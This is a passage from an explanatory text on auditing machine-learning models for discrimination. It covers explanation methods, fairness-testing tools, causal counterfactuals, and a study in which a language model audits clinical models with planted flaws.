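Two models can make the same decisions on nearly all real cases but have different decision boundaries elsewhere. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when both gave a patient the same prediction. In another test, on the German credit records, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision.

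*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 93,510 pairs of explanations across 24 datasets. Even when two models made the same predictions, their SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of comparisons. Rankings tended to agree between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. One reason is that trees can represent interactions between features and linear models cannot.

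SHAP may have described both models correctly, since different models may need different explanations. But the results show why an auditor should not explain a surrogate and attribute the explanation to the bank's model. A company's choice between two equally accurate models also affects the reasons it gives customers.

#### The reference data

In the SHAP calculation above, the reference population was all applicants. Suppose the bank instead uses only applicants from P = 1 postcodes, with the same average income and number of defaults. The average score rises from −0.27 to 0.29, and the postcode's contribution becomes 0.7 × (1 − 1) = 0. The total is still 0.62, with income contributing −0.12 and the default +0.45 as before, so the default now looks like the only thing that counted against the applicant.

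Bordt and colleagues showed the same effect with an artificial dataset of two groups. Changing the reference from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another, although the model and the person stayed the same. The narrower reference is wrong for a discrimination audit because everyone in it bears the same penalty, even though the bank could defend it as a comparison with the applicant's neighbours. The auditor should choose a reference group that does not share the suspect feature, and should record that choice along with the standard.

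### What a correct explanation rules out

Even if everyone agreed on one method and one set of choices, the explanation might reveal nothing about how the model treats other people. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) makes this idea precise.

Let F be a class containing every model the recipient thinks the company might be using. The recipient learns the output for one input, x₀, which narrows F to F(predict), the models that give this output. An explanation narrows it further to F(explain), the models that also produce this explanation. On a random sample of n other inputs, the models in each set can give certain patterns of outputs. The explanation is informative if, for some n, there is a positive probability that F(explain) allows fewer patterns than F(predict). If that probability is zero for every n, the explanation is uninformative,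 and anything the recipient infers about those other inputs is a guess.

For SHAP, they prove that an explanation is uninformative if F contains decision trees of every depth. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. Take the true model f, the applicant x₀, and any finite random sample of other people. Pick any other model g in F that gives x₀ the same output as f does.
2. The SHAP values for x₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀, such as exactly the same income.
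3. If every feature is continuous, the people in a random sample share no exact value with x₀.
4. Change f inside a tiny box around each sampled person, so that it gives that person the output that g would give. Make the boxes small enough to avoid every input that shares a value with x₀, and adjust f elsewhere to keep the average output the same. A deep enough tree can do all of this.
5. The new model has f's SHAP values for x₀ and g's outputs for everyone in the sample.

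Since g could be any model that gives the right output for x₀, the explanation rules out no pattern of outputs for the sample. Günther and colleagues obtain similar results for other methods and show which restrictions on the model make the explanations informative again.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slopes of the score at one input) | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slopes that change at a limited rate |
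| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree below a known depth |
| Anchor with imperfect precision | A tree of any depth | A tree below a known depth |
| Anchor with a precision of 100% | | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree below a known depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

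The result for gradients also applies to any explanation that can be derived from them, including variants of LIME. A counterfactual other than the nearest one also becomes informative if the model's score can change only at a limited rate and the company reports the score of the changed application.

The last row differs from the one above it because the nearest counterfactual guarantees that every application closer to x₀ gets the same decision as x₀. A perfect anchor likewise guarantees the same decision for every input that satisfies its rule. But software usually finds counterfactuals with a search that may not find the nearest one, so most counterfactuals in practice don't provide this guarantee.

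For the classes listed as uninformative, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative. For anchors, this assumes that they do not overlap. Even if a company published a SHAP explanation for every customer it has refused, a reader who knew only that the company used some decision tree could not be certain how it would treat the next applicant.

The theorem is about certainty, so it allows for trees that behave strangely in tiny boxes. A bank is unlikely to train such trees, and a recipient might reasonably think them improbable. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning about how probable a model is to future work, and they accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. Their proofs also assume that features take a continuous range of values. The running example does not fit, because many applicants share the same postcode and the same number of defaults.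 Real credit models that use many amounts, dates and ratios come closer.

An auditor should ask the bank for a fact about its model along with each explanation, such as the maximum depth of its trees or a limit on how fast the score can change. The explanation cannot supply that fact, so the auditor needs documents or access to the model to confirm it. Even then, being informative is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation could meet it by determining the decision for just a handful of nearly identical applicants and still be of little use.

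### Fewer queries with explanations

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) seems to reach the opposite result, that a single explanation can be enough to complete an audit. The auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to a chosen feature, meaning that at least one matched pair differing only in that feature gets different decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can send random matched pairs. As calculated earlier, 59 pairs give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one flipped decision if 5 per cent of pairs flip.

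Now suppose the auditor knows that the model is linear, and the company answers each query with the decision and the nearest counterfactual. The boundary of a linear model is flat. The shortest route from a point to a flat boundary is at right angles to it, and that is the direction of the model's weights, w. Ignoring the tiny extra step needed to cross the boundary, the change is

x′ − x = −(z/‖w‖²) × w

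where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For the bank it is 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.49 = 1.66. The applicant's score is 0.62, so the multiplier is 0.62/1.66, or about 0.373, and the nearest counterfactual changes her application as follows:

| | Weight | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 0.9 | −0.336 | 0.664 |
| Income (thousands) | −0.6 | +0.224 | 3.024 |
| Postcode | 0.7 | −0.261 | 0.739 |

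The postcode changes, so its weight is not zero, and the auditor has the answer after one query. Dividing 0.261 by 0.224 gives about 1.167, so the penalty for a P = 1 postcode is equivalent to €1,167 of monthly income. In the section on access, finding that figure from decisions alone took about 20 queries.

The guarantee depends on allowing fractional values, but no applicant can have two-thirds of a default. If the bank may return only possible applications, two tie for the nearest at a distance of 1, one with the default removed and the other with the postcode changed. If the bank reported the one with the default removed, an auditor who applied the one-query rule would see the postcode unchanged and wrongly conclude that it had no effect. The warning from Wachter and colleagues then applies again.

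Other kinds of explanation save the auditor fewer queries. In the worst case, anchors are no more helpful to an auditor of a linear model than decisions alone, because an anchor can be truthful and still cover only points that reveal nothing new about the boundary. Typical anchors did better in experiments. On income data, an auditor who used them needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate the model's weights equally well.

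For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path as the explanation, meaning the series of tests that an input passes through on its way to a leaf. If the suspect feature appears in a path, the auditor stops. If not, the auditor changes a value to reach another branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were far lower:

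| Data and suspect feature | Tree depth | Nodes | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, gender | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Some of this saving arises because a path discloses more than an ordinary "grant" or "refuse" does, by including the features the tree tested.

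*XAudit* and the theorem of Günther and colleagues are consistent because they make different assumptions about what the auditor knows. The *XAudit* auditor knows beforehand that the model is linear, and in a linear model a single direction fixes the relative size of all the weights. Günther and colleagues use linear models as their first example of informative explanations, since the score and its slopes at one point determine the whole function. When they add wiggles too small to alter the models' general behaviour, the slopes at one point become uninformative. If the bank used a complicated model, the nearest counterfactual would still guarantee the same decision for all closer applications, but its direction would show only how the boundary ran at that point. The postcode might have no effect there but a large one elsewhere.

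The path results are consistent with this. A complete path works like a perfect anchor, because every input that passes the same tests reaches the same leaf, and Günther and colleagues find perfect anchors informative for trees of any depth. An informative path is not necessarily sufficient, though, and a large tree may still require many paths before the suspect feature appears.

Because explanations are ambiguous, Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query a system should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. *XAudit* shows that this can take more queries than using the explanations when the model is known to be simple, which matters when queries are scarce. But explanations reduce the number of queries only if they are truthful, and checking them takes queries too. To verify an anchor's stated precision to within a margin Δ, an auditor needs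 on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Detecting a flip rate of Δ with random matched pairs takes only about 1/Δ pairs, so an auditor who doubts the bank's anchors does better to send the pairs.

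## Generating challenge inputs

A surrogate or an explanation can suggest that the bank's model penalises a postcode, but the auditor needs the model's own outputs to prove it. A challenge input is an input built to confirm or refute a claim about the model. The auditor works out which output would contradict the claim, then looks for an application likely to produce that output.

### Matched pairs

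Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them paired job applications that differ in a detail such as the applicant's name. An employer would notice two otherwise identical CVs, so the researchers have to vary other details as well, and they need many employers to separate the effect of the name from chance. An auditor can submit the same application to a model twice with a single change:

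1. Choose the feature to test and the values to compare.
2. Submit an application.
3. Copy it, change only that feature, and submit the copy.
4. Submit the original again. If the answer differs from the first time, the model is partly random or the bank has changed it, and one pair is not enough.
5. Record both decisions, and the scores if the bank returns them.
6. Repeat with other applications and report the share of pairs that got different decisions.

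Changing the refused applicant's postcode from P = 1 to P = 0 moves z from 0.62 to −0.08, and the bank lends. Nothing else in the application changed, so this proves that the refusal depended on her postcode. It also refutes any statement by the bank that its model ignores postcodes, or that it would have refused her wherever she lived. Removing her default instead also reverses the refusal, so the bank refused her because of the two together, not the postcode alone.

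The pair does not show whether the bank has a lawful reason for using the postcode. The bank might reply that borrowers in those postcodes default more often than others with the same income and record. The auditor would need repayment data to check this, and a lawyer would have to judge whether a higher default rate justifies the penalty.

One pair also can't show how many people the postcode affects. Suppose that 62.5 per cent of applicants have no defaults, 25 per cent have one and 12.5 per cent have two, and that incomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of €2,600 and a standard deviation of €1,000, whatever the person's defaults or postcode. Changing the postcode then reverses the decision for about 30 per cent of applicants. Most of these people live in P = 0 postcodes and got their loans. Since only 20 per cent of applicants live in P = 1 postcodes, the bank refuses about 6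 per cent of all applicants because of where they live. The auditor should report both the share of applicants whose decision depends on the postcode and the share refused a loan because of it.

### Random and directed search

If the auditor does not know which applicants a feature affects, software can look for them. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced a program called Themis that does this at random. It needs only a description of the valid inputs, such as the permitted range of each field:

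1. Draw a random input that fits the description.
2. Submit it once for each value of the protected feature.
3. Count it as discriminatory if the decisions differ.
4. Repeat, and report the discriminatory share of all the inputs drawn.

Themis can be used without knowing the correct decision, because a difference between the answers is itself the fault. Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 pieces of software, 12 of which came from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Some of the techniques for removing discrimination failed badly. In the worst case, the resulting software discriminated on 98 per cent of one part of the input space.

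Random search gives a fair estimate of how common the fault is among the inputs it draws from, but wastes most of its queries when the fault is rare. Later tools therefore direct the search. Aequitas samples at random until it finds a discriminatory input, then searches nearby for more (*Machine Learning Testing*, 2019). *Fairness Testing*, a 2022 survey, explains that this nearby search changes the unprotected features.

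This works because discriminatory inputs tend to lie close together. The auditor starts from the refused applicant's income of €2,800, changes it in steps of €100, and finds 11 more pairs that flip, one at €2,700 and ten from €2,900 to €3,800. But all 11 reveal the same fault, so they add little to the evidence from the first pair.

Other tools differ mainly in how they choose where to look:

- ADF, the method in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), follows the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes move the score fastest. It first moves inputs towards the decision boundary and then searches around each find. This requires access to the model's internals, although an auditor who receives scores can estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly, at the cost of an extra query per feature.
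- ExpGA uses explanations to pick promising starting points, then a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates.
- SG and AFT fit a decision tree to the audited model's answers, look for discriminatory pairs in the tree, and check them on the model. Searching the tree uses no queries, but one tree may be a poor imitation of a complicated model.

In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) gave four black-box tools an hour each on ten combinations of dataset and protected feature. Their own method, BoxQTE, uses the internal structure of the audited trees, so they could also calculate the share of all possible inputs that the protected feature affects. The table shows six of the ten combinations and the overall average.

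| Data and protected feature | Inputs affected | Found by AFT | Found by ExpGA | Found by Themis | Found by SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8.2% | 155,892 | 6,942 | 2,257 | 1,744 |
| German credit, gender | 2.2% | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 | 649 |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.5% | 3,793 | 319 | 1,678 | 113 |
| Census income, age | 0.36% | 94,328 | 6,801 | 91 | 309 |
| Law school, age | 0.09% | 0 | 18,481 | 75 | 0 |
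| German credit, age | 0.04% | 66 | 1,930 | 12 | 29 |
| Average of all ten | | 41,219 | 7,989 | 771 | 294 |

AFT found the most cases on average, but none in the law school data, where ExpGA found more than 18,000. An auditor who relied on AFT alone would have cleared a model that discriminates. The counts are also a poor guide to how common the fault is. For gender, AFT found about 25 times as many cases in the census data as in COMPAS, although the fault affects a smaller share of the possible inputs in the census data. Even the exact share is a share of possible inputs, many of which would not resemble any real applicant.

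The ranking of tools can change between studies. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) introduced the approach behind SG and reported that it found 3.72 times as many discriminatory cases as Themis over 12 benchmarks. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, however, SG found fewer cases than Themis.

An hour of unlimited queries is also a luxury that few banks would grant, so the number of finds per query matters more to an auditor. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, had each of six tools generate 10,000 inputs. They then added a method of their own, CausalFT, which uses the model's training data to estimate which other feature the protected one affects most. For age in census data, this might be marital status. CausalFT keeps both features varied and lets the tool alter the rest. These are the results for five of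 the tools on a neural network trained on census data, with gender as the protected feature:

| Tool | Needs the model's internals | Discriminatory inputs per 10,000 | With CausalFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronFair | Yes | 3,250 | 3,610 |
| EIDIG | Yes | 3,080 | 3,010 |
| ADF | Yes | 2,720 | 2,840 |
| ExpGA | No | 2,670 | 2,490 |
| SG | No | 2,260 | 2,480 |

CausalFT improved the results in 93 per cent of 1,296 comparisons across datasets, models and measures, though it made two of these five slightly worse. The tools with access to internals had an advantage, but roughly one in every four or five inputs that SG and ExpGA generated was still discriminatory. *FairLint-DL* (2026) lists SG and ExpGA among the main black-box generators, along with Aequitas, AFT and LIMI.

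An auditor who finds thousands of discriminatory inputs has to decide which to show to a regulator. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by severity. The method tries every combination of protected features, keeps everything else about the person fixed, and counts how many clearly different outputs the model gives. In one census example with 90 combinations, the search found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs, but only about four of them reached the maximum of 19 different outputs. The search uses the model's internals, but an auditor who receives scores can rank inputs the same way by submitting each one with each of the 90 combinations.

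Akash and colleagues' method analyses a network mathematically instead of sampling its outputs, so it can also sometimes prove that the network does not discriminate, which no number of queries can do.

### Tests of direction

A matched pair tests whether a feature has any effect. For a feature that may legitimately count, such as income, the auditor instead tests whether it counts in the right direction:

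1. Choose a feature and the direction in which it should move the score.
2. Take an application and raise the feature in small steps, leaving the rest unchanged.
3. Submit each version.
4. Report a fault if the score ever moves the wrong way. If the bank returns only decisions, report a fault if an improvement turns a loan into a refusal.

In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a rule that specifies how the answers to two related inputs should compare. A tester can check it without knowing the correct answer to either input.

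The bank's formula passes this test for income. It would fail if the bank also added 0.8 to z for monthly incomes above €6,000, on the theory that such incomes are often false. Someone with three defaults and P = 0 would then get a loan with an income of €5,900, where z is −0.14, but be refused with an income of €6,100, where z is 0.54.

The auditor could easily miss this fault. The added 0.8 equals the effect of a €1,333 change in income, so if the auditor tested incomes in steps of €1,500, the score would appear to fall throughout. An auditor who saw only decisions would notice nothing when testing someone with no defaults, because that person would get a loan on both sides of €6,000. The steps therefore need to be small, and when the bank withholds scores, the applications need to be close to the threshold.

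A test of direction can also use two real people. Suppose the auditor finds two applicants with one default each, and the bank refused the one earning €2,800 but lent to the one earning €2,700. If income can only help, another feature must have counted against the better-paid applicant. In the running example that feature is the postcode, since the lower-paid applicant has P = 0 and z = −0.02. The auditor did not have to suspect the postcode beforehand or invent an applicant.

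### Searching along the decision boundary

A protected feature can reverse a decision only if the score is close enough to the threshold, so it saves queries to find the threshold first. An auditor who sees only decisions can do this by the repeated halving described earlier:

1. Take one application that the bank refuses and one that it accepts, both with the same value of the protected feature.
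2. Halve the range between them until the two ends are close together.
3. Change the protected feature at both ends and submit them again.

The auditor can start with the refused applicant, who earns €2,800, and someone like her who earns €4,800. Halfway between them, at €3,800, z is 0.02 and the bank refuses the loan. Changing the postcode at that income turns the refusal into a loan, so the auditor finds a flip after halving the range once.

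The method can find effects that hardly matter. If the postcode's weight were 0.01 instead of 0.7, the penalty would equal only €17 of monthly income, and random pairs would usually miss it. But seven halvings of a €2,000 range containing the boundary would leave the two ends less than €16 apart, so changing the postcode would still reverse one of the decisions. A reversal near the boundary therefore proves that the postcode has an effect, but not that the effect is large. To measure it, the auditor has to compare the income thresholds for the two postcodes, as before.

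Halving also works poorly on features with no midpoint, such as occupation, and a point halfway between two real people may not describe any real person. LIMI, the tool in *Latent Imitator* (2023), searches for the boundary in a different space to avoid this.

### Realistic inputs from a generative model

A generative model learns from existing records to produce new ones that resemble them. Many generative models represent each record as a short list of numbers, and the set of all such lists is called the latent space. A decoder turns any point in that space back into a full record. Moving a short distance in the latent space usually changes several features together, the way they vary among real people.

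LIMI fits an approximate decision boundary in the latent space, moves random points to it in one step, and tests two candidates around each moved point. The resulting inputs are close to the model's boundary and look more natural than those from a search that alters fields independently.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, look for a realistic version of one particular input that gets the other decision. They minimise

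distance(x, G(u)) + λ × loss(f(G(u)), y′)

where x is the original input, u is a point in the latent space, G(u) is the record the decoder makes from it, f is the audited model, and y′ is the other decision. The loss is small when the model gives that decision. The search works as follows:

1. Convert x into its point in the latent space.
2. Move the point in small steps that reduce the total.
3. Stop when the model's decision changes, and decode that point.

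The steps follow the model's gradient, so the published version needs more than black-box access.

Joshi and colleagues used the method to detect bias by working backwards from a changed decision. They trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond in photographs of celebrities. One learned from all the photographs with either hair colour, and the other only from black-haired men and blonde women. For each photograph, they generated a version that the hair classifier labelled as the other colour, then used a separate classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. It had changed in 17 per cent of cases for the first classifier and 43 per cent for the second. A figure above zero does not prove that anyone trained the classifier on skewed data, as the first result shows, so auditors should compare the score with another model's.

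Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, achieve something similar with queries alone. Their method, ABELE, has six steps:

1. Convert the input into its point in the latent space.
2. Generate nearby points, aiming for a mixture of both decisions.
3. Discard points that a second network, trained to spot fakes, judges unrealistic.
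4. Decode the rest and submit them to the audited model.
5. Fit a decision tree to the answers, and read from it the rule for the original decision and the nearest rules for a different one.
6. Generate new realistic inputs that satisfy each rule.

ABELE gives the user examples that get the same decision as the original input and examples that get a different one. Guidotti and colleagues tested it only on images, so an auditor would have to adapt it to loan applications and check that it still works. A generator can also fail to reproduce unusual people, as with the synthetic records discussed earlier.

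To keep an input realistic, the generator may change an applicant's postcode, income and occupation together. If the bank then lends, the auditor cannot tell which change was responsible. A matched pair, which differs in only one feature, isolates the cause but may be unrealistic.

### Impossible people and untouched proxies

The main objection to matched pairs is that changing one field can produce a person who could not exist. *FairLay-ML* (2024) gives the example of changing "male" to "female" in a record that also contains the word "husband". If the decision changes, the model may be reacting to the contradiction, in which case the auditor would report discrimination where there is none. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges this weakness in its method and suggests adding rules, for example that nobody below a certain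 age is married. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) updates the dependent fields along with the protected one.

In *TabChange*, Dahal, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured how often the problem arises. They extracted rules about which values occur together in each dataset, changed one attribute in each test record, and checked whether the record still obeyed them. Changing race alone broke no rules in the COMPAS or census data. In the German credit data, only 45 per cent of records still obeyed the rules after a change of sex, and 43 per cent after a change of age.

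The credit result casts doubt on the paper's own proposal, which is to change an attribute alone when it has only a weak statistical link to each other feature. By that test, sex and age in the credit data were safe to change, yet more than half of the records broke the rules. The test compares features two at a time, so it may miss rules that involve more than two. Some of the rules may also have arisen by chance, since the dataset has only 1,000 records.

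How much realism matters depends on the claim being tested. The claim that a feature never affects the score covers every input the model could receive, so even an application from an impossible person can refute it. Galhotra and colleagues warn that testing only realistic inputs may hide discrimination. But an impossible person's score is poor evidence of how the bank treats its customers, because a complicated model may behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike its training data. This objection does not apply to the refused applicant's pair, because her colleague has the same pay and the same default and lives a few streets away.

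Changing only a protected attribute can also produce the opposite error, because its proxies stay the same. Suppose the application form asked for ethnicity but the bank's formula ignored the answer. Changing ethnicity would never affect z, so every pair would pass, even though the bank refuses about 6 per cent of applicants because they live in mostly minority postcodes.

#### The causal reply

Some researchers address both problems with a structural causal model, which combines a diagram of which features affect which with an equation for each feature. The auditor changes the protected attribute and then recalculates everything that depends on it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes the corresponding standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires the prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes in a causally consistent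 way.

Suppose that, according to such a model, the refused applicant would earn €300 more and live in a P = 0 postcode if she belonged to the majority. Her z would fall from 0.62 to −0.26; 0.70 of the drop would come from the postcode and 0.18 from income. The bank would then lend to her, so its model fails the standard.

The bank may object that it is entitled to consider income, whatever caused the difference in pay. Path-specific fairness allows for this by permitting some causal routes and blocking others, and lawyers have to decide which to block. If they block only the postcode route, the auditor leaves her income at €2,800, z falls to −0.08, and the model still fails. If they block only the income route, her postcode stays the same, z falls to 0.44, and the model passes in her case because the bank refuses her either way.

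It is hard to know whether the diagram is right. Suppose a minority applicant has one default, P = 0 and an income of €2,500, which gives her a z of 0.10, and the bank refuses her. If minority applicants earn €300 less because employers discriminate, her majority counterpart earns €2,800 and gets the loan. If they earn less only because they are younger on average, changing her ethnicity does not change her income, and the bank still refuses her. The income gap in the bank's records could fit either explanation.

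Dahal and colleagues point out that software for discovering causal diagrams makes mistakes, so experts have to check its results for each new dataset. Writing about the fairness of explanations, Popoola and Sheppard argue that observed data cannot identify causal effects without causal assumptions. More records would not remove the need for these assumptions.

A generative model can do without the diagram by learning how features vary together. When an attribute is strongly linked to others, TabChange removes information about its old value from the record's latent representation, then decodes the representation with the new value. When TabChange changed the sex recorded in the census data, 99.8 per cent of the new records satisfied the rules, and they were closer to the originals than those from an older generative method. TabChange did better than two competing methods in 8 of 11 tests,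 but on one health insurance dataset the older method produced the best valid record for 97 per cent of people and TabChange for under 2 per cent.

Such a model learns correlations, which may not be causal. If applicants from the ethnic majority have fewer defaults in the data, the model might delete the refused applicant's default when it changes her ethnicity. Her z would then fall to −0.28 even with her postcode unchanged, and the bank would lend. The auditor would blame ethnicity for a reversal caused by deleting the default.

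An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by testing a suspected proxy directly. Changing the postcode shows how the bank's model uses it, and requires no theory of how ethnicity affects where people live. The auditor does need such a theory to call the result ethnic discrimination, and should then repeat the test under each plausible causal diagram and report any case in which the verdict changes.

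### Measuring the burden on each group

Searches for discriminatory pairs usually show that such pairs exist, but *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) observes that they do not establish whether a gap between groups is statistically significant. An auditor can use counterfactual explanations to compare whole groups, by finding the smallest change that would have got each refused person a loan and then comparing how large a change each group needs.

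Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2020), in *CERTIFAI*, call the average change a group's burden:

Burden(g) = average of d(x, c*) over the people x in group g

Here c* is the closest counterfactual for x, and d is the distance between them. They find c* by a genetic algorithm that needs only queries:

1. Generate random applications and keep those that get the other decision.
2. Select the ones closest to x.
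3. Alter some of their values at random, and swap values between them.
4. Discard any that no longer get the other decision.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds and keep the closest.

Burden can reveal a difference between groups that refusal rates miss. In the 200 applications used earlier to compare refusal rates, the two groups' rates were equal. But the refused minority applicants, with incomes of €2,800 a month in P = 1 postcodes, needed about €1,034 more a month to be approved, while the refused majority applicants, with €2,400 in P = 0 postcodes, needed only €267. The burden on the minority is nearly four times as large.

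Sharma and colleagues applied the measure to people with unfavourable predictions in a census income dataset. The burden was higher for people recorded as Black or "Other" than for the remaining racial groups. The researchers treat this difference as a sign that the model may be unfair.

It is only a sign, because burden also reflects people's circumstances. If the bank deleted its postcode term without changing the other weights, everyone with one default would need to earn €2,667. A group whose refused members earned €2,000 would have a burden of €667, compared with €267 for a group whose refused members earned €2,400, even though the bank applied the same rule to both. Matched pairs can separate these explanations, because changing the postcode would no longer reverse any decision.

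The measure also depends on which changes the auditor allows. In a test on diabetes predictions, the unrestricted search proposed cutting one person's body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which is not feasible. CERTIFAI lets the user hold certain features fixed or limit their range. For the bank, the auditor should hold the postcode fixed. Otherwise the search might treat a move across the postcode line as a small change for some minority applicants, and the burden would not show the penalty it was supposed to measure. The search may also miss the closest counterfactual, and if it does so more often for one group, that group's burden will look too high.

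Later audits of recourse compare more than the average distance. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes three: FACTS compares recourse between subgroups that share certain features, GLOBE-CE looks for directions of change that work across a whole group, and FGCE groups people whose counterfactuals are similar. Among the measures the paper discusses are equal effectiveness, which compares how many people in each group can obtain the better decision, and equal choice, which compares how many workable options each group has. In the 200 applications, a raise of €300 a month would get loans for all 30 refused majority applicants and for none of the 30 refused minority applicants.

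These measures can be unstable. Ezzeddine and colleagues cite a finding that small changes to the data can make recourse up to 20 times more burdensome for marginalised groups. Before reporting a difference in burden, an auditor should alter the applications slightly, repeat the search, and check that the difference remains.

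## Testing the audit on models with known faults

If 59 random matched pairs produce no flip, the auditor can calculate the chance of having missed a fault. No such calculation exists for a surrogate, a SHAP explanation or a language model that chooses its own queries. If one of these methods reports no faults, the bank's model may be sound or the method may have missed something, and if it reports ten, some may not exist. People outside the bank can't count missed faults or false reports there because they don't know what the model contains. Researchers count these errors on models with planted flaws, which are known faults added to test whether an audit finds them.

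### Planting and hiding a flaw

A test of this kind has six steps:

1. Train several models and check that they are free of serious faults.
2. Copy them, plant one flaw in each copy, and confirm that the flaw changes the copy's answers.
3. Mix the copies with the clean models under random names.
4. Write down what will count as finding a flaw and what will count as a false report.
5. Let the auditor examine every model with the access a real audit would allow.
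6. Apply the written rules, preferably by program, and count the flaws found, the flaws missed and the false reports.

The test includes clean models because an auditor could otherwise get a perfect score by calling every model faulty. The scoring rules are also fixed in advance, so that a researcher can't read a vague report as a success after seeing which flaw it was supposed to describe.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, followed this procedure with models trained on the International Stroke Trial, a public dataset of 19,435 real patients. They trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each by adding a function δ to the model's log-odds, for 32 models in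 all. The table shows the three kinds of flaw, with an equivalent of each for the bank's formula.

| Planted flaw | Change to the stroke model | Equivalent for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | Subtract 1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Subtract 1.0 for people with a default who earn over €4,000 |
| Reversed risk factor | Turn one factor's effect into its opposite | Change the weight on defaults from 0.9 to −0.9 |
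| Implausible step | Add or subtract 1.0 above a cut point in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke | Add 1.0 for incomes above €6,000 |

The reversal sets δ to minus twice the factor's effect. In the bank's formula, δ is −2 × 0.9D = −1.8D. This leaves a weight of −0.9, so each default would make an applicant look safer. A change of 1.0 has the same effect as a €1,667 change in monthly income, so most of these flaws are larger than the bank's postcode penalty.

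The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. Its only tool ran the code it wrote and returned the audited model's log-odds. In an early version, the tool's error messages showed the layer of code that added the flaw. Liu and Yang fixed this before the first run to keep the flaws hidden. After the runs, they checked all 1,219 tool calls and found none that tried to look inside a model instead of querying it.

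### What GPT-6 Astra found

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only queries. A run typically took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls, though one call could query the model on many invented patients. In each run, Astra had to write a surrogate and list the model's problems and any unexpected relationships.

The surrogates matched the audited models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an additive surrogate that an analyst specified. But they were much harder to read, with a median of 128 terms versus the analyst's 42.

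The audit found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. All three misses were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are). That effect averaged 0.29, the smallest of those reversed. The others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. In the bank's formula, 0.29 is equivalent to about €480 of monthly income.

Because the three runs on each model always agreed, they provide little more information than one run would. Liu and Yang therefore based the margin of error on 24 models instead of 72 runs, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent. The agreement also suggests that repeating the same audit with the same language model is unlikely to catch faults that the first run missed.

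#### Failed reports and false reports

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them. Sixty per cent failed under the rule fixed in advance, whereas Liu and Yang had expected at most 10 per cent to fail.

The rule asked about average behaviour. A reported step, for example, passed only if the model's average output jumped by at least 0.25 at the reported cut point. Many reports instead described a smaller jump, or something the model did only to patients with a certain profile. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures by what the model actually did:

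| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The 60 per cent is therefore the share of reports that did not meet a preset standard of importance, while the 15 per cent is closer to a rate of false reports. Even the 15 per cent may be slightly too high, since some of the 164 may be true of profiles too rare for the check to detect.

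Most of the small problems were hardly worth reporting. Nearly all were steps in the predictions of models built from decision trees or similar parts, which produce such steps by design. The problems' median size was 0.15, equivalent to €250 of monthly income at the bank, and one in eight was below 0.05, or about €83. The "smaller" category had no lower limit, so it could include reports of trivial problems.

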